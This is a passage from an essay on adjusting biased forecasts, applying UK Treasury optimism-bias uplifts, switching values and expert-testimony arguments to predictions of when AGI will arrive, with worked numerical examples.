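| Equipment and development, including software | 200% | 54% |

*The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's manual for assessing public spending, still requires an adjustment, which departments should base on their own past forecasting errors where they can. The adjustment applies to every proposal, so officials do not have to accuse anyone of bias. Flyvbjerg has a professional stake in the method because the transport department hired him to develop its figures, but departments can test his claim against their own completed projects.

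### Why AI has no standard uplift

No one can calculate an uplift for AGI forecasts without a group of completed AGI projects, and there are none. Forecasters could use other technologies instead, but the uplift would depend largely on which ones they chose. The Human Brain Project and Japan's Fifth Generation programme suggest adding many years to an ambitious date, while Nvidia's recent revenue forecasts, which were too low, suggest moving it earlier. Flyvbjerg accepts that a suitable group is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that the method may miss outcomes with no precedent.

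A correction could also be based on the forecaster's own record, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence available to outsiders. Most people cannot check a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130 today, but anyone there on the day can, and dated AI forecasts become checkable in the same way. Elon Musk's promises about self-driving cars come closest to such a record, but they are too few and too closely related to give a reliable percentage by which to discount AGI forecasts.

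Mott MacDonald had too little data to recommend an uplift for overestimated benefits, so the Treasury's guidance tells officials to work out a "switching value", the point at which a change in an assumption would change the decision. Readers of AI forecasts can do the same. Suppose a government would start preparing for AGI if it expected AGI within ten years. Every date in the table falls within that period, so the government should start preparing and does not need to settle how biased the laboratory leader is. If its threshold were five years, it would start only if it took the leader's forecast at face value, so the size of the bias would matter a great deal.

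### Discounting for the same fault twice

As officials deal with particular risks, they have to reduce the uplift. In HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), a £100 million civil engineering project starts with an uplift of £66 million. The planners then spend £10 million to prevent a problem that would have cost £30 million. The project now costs £110 million, and the uplift falls to £36 million because the original uplift allowed for such problems.

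Discounting Musk's forecasts because earlier ones came true late or not at all, and then again because he owns shares, can count the same bias twice. If his shares made him too optimistic, the missed dates already reflect that. His stake should change the estimate further only if it has grown or the new forecast gives him more to gain.

Readers can also count a forecast twice. If their own estimate comes from a survey whose respondents had read the laboratory leader's prediction, that prediction has already influenced the estimate. Giving the prediction its full weight would then move the estimate too far.

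### When the insider knows more

A person with a stake may also have better information than anyone without one. Suppose the same reader, who expects AGI in 8 years with a standard deviation of 5, can consult only one of two people. A laboratory researcher has an honest error of 1 year and a bias of 3 years, give or take 2. A neutral academic has no bias but an honest error of 5 years. After correcting for the bias, the reader would have a standard deviation of 2.0 years with the researcher's forecast and 3.5 with the academic's, so the researcher is the better source despite the stake.

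If the reader knows the researcher's bias only to within 6 years, the standard deviation becomes 3.9 and the academic is slightly more useful. The two are equally useful when the uncertainty about the bias is about 4.9 years. Whether to prefer an insider therefore depends on both the size of the bias and how well the reader can estimate it.

### Doubting only the other side

Goldman's advice to prefer the unbiased expert helps only if there is one. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what to do when every expert may have interests of their own, or when listeners cannot tell which ones do. People following the dispute over AGI are certainly in this position, which Guerrero suggests is common.

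Suppose a founder says AGI is 2 years away and a sceptic says 20, and each has shifted the date by 3 years in the direction that suits them. The two forecasts average 11 years, and so do the corrected ones, 5 and 17. A reader who corrects only the founder's forecast gets an average of 12.5, while one who corrects only the sceptic's gets 9.5. In this example, correcting only one forecast gives a worse average than correcting neither, and the two readers end up three years apart when they would have agreed if both had ignored the stakes.

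Knowing about this mistake may not be enough to avoid it. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that unconscious biases can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. It is safer to decide how much to discount a forecast for a particular stake before learning which date the forecaster gave. Someone who would halve the weight of a forecast from a founder with most of their wealth in an AI company should do the same for a sceptic with most of their wealth in a rival method.
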